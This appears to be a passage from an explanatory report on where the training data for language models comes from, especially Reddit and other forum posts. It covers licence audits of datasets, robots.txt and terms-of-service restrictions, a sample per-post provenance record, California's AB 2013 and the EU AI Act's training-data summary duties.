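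*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into numerical codes for search. The model has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Of its 21 declared training datasets, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. According to the model's documentation, Reddit comments from 2015 to 2018 supplied about 726 million of its 1.17 billion training pairs. A company that builds a help-desk search tool on the model is relying largely on Reddit conversations, which the licence label does not disclose.

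The last step, from model to synthetic text, obscures the origin most, because Ben's own sentences are gone. The contract terms also change, since some model developers restrict how people may use a model's output. OpenAI, for example, forbids using its models' output to develop competing models.

Rewriting can also protect people. A synthetic version of the Lyon woman's post might keep the useful information about stopping an antidepressant and leave out anything that identifies her. But if the rewriting model keeps an unusual detail, she will find it harder to discover that detail and complain about it. Developers can avoid most of this loss of provenance by recording which posts they gave the model to rewrite. The name of Olmo 3's "Reddit To Flashcards" set at least shows which platform the posts came from.

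### Terms-compliant data and author consent

Gao and colleagues were unusually open about the origins of The Pile, their large collection of pretraining text. They published documentation for the dataset and judged each of its 22 components by three tests:

- **Public:** anyone can easily get the data on the internet for free.
- **Terms-compliant:** the collectors obtained and used it in a way known to fit the terms of the site that hosts it.
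- **Author consent:** the people who wrote it agreed to the use of their data, or could not reasonably have assumed that nobody would use it for purposes such as research.

"The Pile: An 800GB Dataset of Diverse Text for Language Modeling" treated unclear consent as a refusal. All 22 of the dataset's components were public, 17 complied with terms of use and 12 had author consent. Five neither complied with the terms nor had author consent, including Books3, a collection of pirated books, and YouTube subtitles that the dataset's creators gathered through an unofficial API.

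Of the two forums in The Pile, Stack Exchange passed all three tests, while comments from Hacker News, a discussion site for technology news, passed only the first two. Stack Exchange presumably passed because its users publish under a Creative Commons licence. But agreeing to reuse in general, or to research, is a looser standard than agreeing to a particular use, and the users who defaced their answers in 2024 evidently hadn't expected to help train ChatGPT.

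Books3 shows a weakness in the second test. Gao and colleagues note that their use of it complied with the hosting site's terms, but that the site had no permission from the books' owners. They were right to count it as a failure anyway, since a host with no rights to the books can grant no more permission than the student's MIT label did.

Gao and colleagues defended including the five components in The Pile by arguing that the data was already circulating widely, so one more copy did little extra harm. That may be true of any single copy, but every later collector can make the same argument, and The Pile became a source for others. Jewitt and colleagues found no declared licence for The Pile on Hugging Face and traced it to 2,139 applications.

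### Audits of fine-tuning data

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, has done the most to reconstruct missing records. Its paper *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data containing 1,858 datasets. The collections included Stanford's Reddit preferences and OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries. Annotators gathered every licence mentioned on GitHub, Hugging Face and the research index Papers with Code, and in the datasets' own papers. They then looked for licences that the creators had given to the data itself rather than to the accompanying code. If they found several for a dataset, they classified it by the strictest.

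GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code gave no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. After annotators searched for the missing licences, the share without one fell to 31%, so most of them existed somewhere. The licence shown was more permissive than the real one for 29% of datasets on GitHub, 27% on Hugging Face and 16% on Papers with Code, often because people had mistaken the code's licence for the data's.

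Mahari and colleagues checked the licences that dataset creators had declared, and they warn that creators may not own the rights they license. For a dataset of forum posts, this is a bigger problem than a mislabelled licence. The student's cooking dataset would pass the audit as correctly labelled, because the student did choose the MIT licence.

Volunteers also read about 500 papers to find out where the text originally came from. Social media supplied 15.9% of the datasets, second only to encyclopaedias at 21.5%. Reddit accounted for 6.2% and Twitter for 4.0%.

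A larger audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered 3,916 datasets released between 1990 and 2024. Social media had grown more than any other source of speech and video, with YouTube providing 71% of the video and 69% of the speech. Websites and encyclopaedias still supplied most of the text. Synthetic text was the fastest-growing text source, rising from under 0.1% of the amount taken from encyclopaedias in 2020 to 10% in 2024.

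The audit also compared each dataset's licence with the terms of its sources. Only 21% of the text, measured in tokens, was in datasets with a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% had a source that restricted commercial use, often because a model from OpenAI or a similar company had written part of the text. One restricted source seems to have been enough for a whole dataset to count, so the share of text that was itself restricted could be lower. A developer who wants to leave out the restricted part needs a record for each source, which most collections don't provide.

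### Robots.txt and terms that disagree

In *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the Data Provenance Initiative examined 14,000 of the websites that supplied three large pretraining collections. It used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to retrieve monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024.

The share of text from sites whose robots.txt completely blocked at least one major AI or archiving crawler rose from about 1% in mid-2023 to 5–7% in April 2024. On the largest and best-maintained sites, it rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year. News sites, forums and social media drove most of the increase. Terms of service were stricter still, restricting 45% of the text in C4, one of the three collections studied.

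Sites' terms of use and robots.txt files often disagreed. Longpre and colleagues report 35.1% for terms against crawling with no robots.txt file, and 20.3% for a restrictive file with no terms. Nearly all large sites had both documents by 2024, so these percentages presumably describe only the sites that lacked one of them. Other mismatches arose because terms can allow search engines and forbid AI training, while robots.txt works by naming crawlers, so owners have to know the names. About 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "claude-web", names that Anthropic said it didn't own, but not its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

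A year later, *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) still counted Claude-Web as an Anthropic crawler, which suggests that researchers find the names confusing too. It found that 9.5% of sites blocked Common Crawl's crawler and 4.0% blocked Google's search crawler. Common Crawl is a non-profit whose copies of the web are a standard source of training text.

Collectors who record only that robots.txt allowed a page may miss a refusal in the site's terms of use. Without dates for both the copy and the refusal, nobody can tell whether a collector ignored the owner's wishes or copied the page before the owner had stated any. Lee and colleagues examined 11.6 million image-and-text pairs from the 50 sites that contributed most to a part of DataComp, and 91% came from sites that completely blocked at least one crawler but not all of them. Most of those blocks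 probably came after the data was collected, since DataComp draws on crawls up to 2022 and OpenAI announced its GPTBot crawler in 2023.

### What happened after 2024

The newest audits also follow data into models and applications. Jewitt and colleagues traced 232,270 routes from datasets on Hugging Face, through models, to applications on GitHub, and found that 62.3% passed through at least one item with no declared licence. When the dataset had no declared licence, the model had a definite one 88.8% of the time, so the uncertainty was usually no longer visible at the model stage.

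Licence conditions were also lost between dataset and application. Permissive licences survived in 95.1% of cases, but share-alike terms, such as those on Stack Exchange answers, survived in only 4.7%. A lost condition is not necessarily a breach, because it is unsettled whether a trained model is an adaptation of the text. Either way, a developer at the end of the chain never learns that the condition existed.

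Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 96.5% of datasets labelled with one of three common permissive licences lacked the licence text that those licences require people to pass on. This is a less serious fault than licensing someone else's posts, and an uploader can fix it quickly by adding the text.

These audits cover only models whose developers name their training datasets in a machine-readable form, about 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face, so the rest could be better or worse. Openness about training data has declined. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Some of the fall reflects a change in what people download, because many of the popular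 models of 2022 were small and used for search or classification.

Good records make cleaner datasets possible. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, used the Initiative's database to choose fine-tuning data. It kept only datasets that had an open licence, contained no model-written text and came from original sources in the public domain. The student's dataset would be excluded because of its source, even though it is labelled with an open licence.

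### What a usable record would hold

One existing form of documentation is the datasheet, proposed in 2018 and modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. It describes a dataset's purpose, contents and collection method. Mahari and colleagues found datasheets hard to combine when a model uses hundreds of datasets, so they designed the Data Provenance Card, a structured file that a program can search and merge with others. The card lists licences, creators and original sources such as Reddit.

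The card leaves out too much for social media posts. It estimates when the data was collected from the dataset's publication date, so it doesn't show which version of a platform's terms applied. It also has no field for deletion, and it describes whole datasets, although people delete posts and give consent individually.

A fuller record would keep an entry for each post. This example entry for Ben's answer uses invented details and assumes that a university collected the answer.

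| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item | Comment k3x9f2a, replying to post 1b7qm4e |
| Source | Reddit, public cooking forum |
| Route | Reddit's Data API, using the university's own key |
| Date collected | March 12, 2024 |
| Terms in force | User agreement of February 15, 2024, and Data API Terms of June 19, 2023, with saved copies of both |
| Platform's permission | Written approval of March 1, 2024, for non-commercial research, including fine-tuning |
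| Deletion status | Online when last checked on November 30, 2026 |
| Consent basis | Author agreed on April 2, 2024, to non-commercial training. No reply from the person who asked the question |
| Used in | Preference pairs 118 and 119, and the model trained in May 2024 |
| Licence offered | Open licence for the university's labels, none for the comment |

The university can see from this entry that it has permission from both Reddit and Ben for the answer, but only from Reddit for the question. If Ben deletes his comment, the university can find the two pairs and the model that used them. A company that wants the dataset for a commercial chatbot can see that neither permission covers that use.

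Collectors need to save a copy of a platform's terms because platforms replace them. Rogers and colleagues point out that the terms may change between the day someone collects data and the day they publish it, and that there is no easy answer as to which version applies. Because a court might choose either version, the collector would need to know what both contained.

Keeping such records takes little work when a developer starts early. Most fields are identical for everything collected in one batch, so the university can store them once and add only the ID, deletion status and consent for each comment. Even at 500 bytes each, the entries for 200,000 comments would take up only 100 megabytes. Reconstructing the same facts later takes a lot of work, as the Initiative's volunteers found with their 500 papers.

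The record also creates a privacy risk because it links a pseudonymous comment to a message in which the commenter may have given a real name. A developer should keep the full entries private and publish totals by source, route and consent basis. A downloader would still learn more from these totals than from an MIT label.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, a California law in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training data. According to Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026), the required details include the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether collection is continuing, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. The law also covers purchased or licensed data and the use of synthetic data.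 It treats fine-tuning that materially changes a system as a new release, so it also applies to companies that only adapt someone else's model.

Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop California from enforcing its AI training data disclosure law against the company. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI relies on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, arguing that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. xAI told the court that the law would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

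In early March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case against it continues. He criticised xAI's reliance on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. Jones Walker's *When courts become the regulator* stresses that he decided only that xAI hadn't met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional.

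xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, took the state's side. Its brief, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues that people need this information to make informed choices as consumers and citizens. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

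The trade-secret argument is somewhat persuasive for the exact mixture of data, which competitors would like to copy, but much weaker for social media posts. X already tells users in its terms that it trains AI on what they write, so xAI would reveal little by listing X as a source.

### The EU's public summary

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty applies to models released since August 2, 2025, and older models have until August 2027. A company that fine-tunes an existing model is normally exempt, because the Commission's guidelines extend the duty only to very large modifications, measured by computing power.

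The template requires more disclosure about scraped data than California's law does. A large developer has to list the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, ranked by amount of content, so reddit.com would almost certainly appear if the developer had scraped it heavily. For data licensed from rightsholders or their representatives, the developer only has to state that it has such agreements and what kind of content they cover. If a paid feed from Reddit counts as licensed data of this kind, a developer that bought it would not have to name Reddit, unlike one that scraped the site heavily. Companies that train on their own users' activity, as Meta and X do, have to name the services it came from.

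The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Anyone can also report a suspected breach through an online complaint tool, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

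### Could an author find out?

Companies vary widely in what they publish about their data. Hugging Face completed the EU template for SmolLM3, a small open model from 2025, and could link to the datasets because they were public. Developers of closed models have tended to publish broad categories. xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 lists data that third parties produced for xAI, data from users or contractors, data generated internally, and public internet data, a category that includes almost every post on the web.

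Neither law would let Ben look up his comment. California does not require a searchable list of works, as Popular AI explains, but a summary can give a source and a collection period, which would be enough for some people to judge whether their posts were used. If a company states that it trained on a full feed of Reddit from 2024, Ben can reasonably assume that his comment was in it. Fine-tuning sets are usually selections, though, and if the company states only that it fine-tuned on selected forum threads, he learns almost nothing about whether his comment was included.

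Summaries can also be wrong, and outsiders have few ways to check them. Disclosures can be doubtful even in a copyright lawsuit, where a company has to answer the other side's questions. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that Meta, in one such case, named only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training data. The judge said the idea that it had used only nine "seems rather fanciful to me".

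Authors in Europe can check more directly, because the GDPR gives people the right to ask a company whether it holds their personal data and to receive a copy. This helps only if the company kept the account name or the comment's ID.

BigCode, an open research project that published a large collection of source code called The Stack, offers a page where programmers can enter their GitHub username, see which of their projects are in the collection and ask to have them removed. A similar page for Reddit posts would need more care, because a survivor's former husband could also enter her account name. The dataset's developer could require people to prove that they control the account, for instance by posting a code from it, but someone who had deleted the account could not do that.
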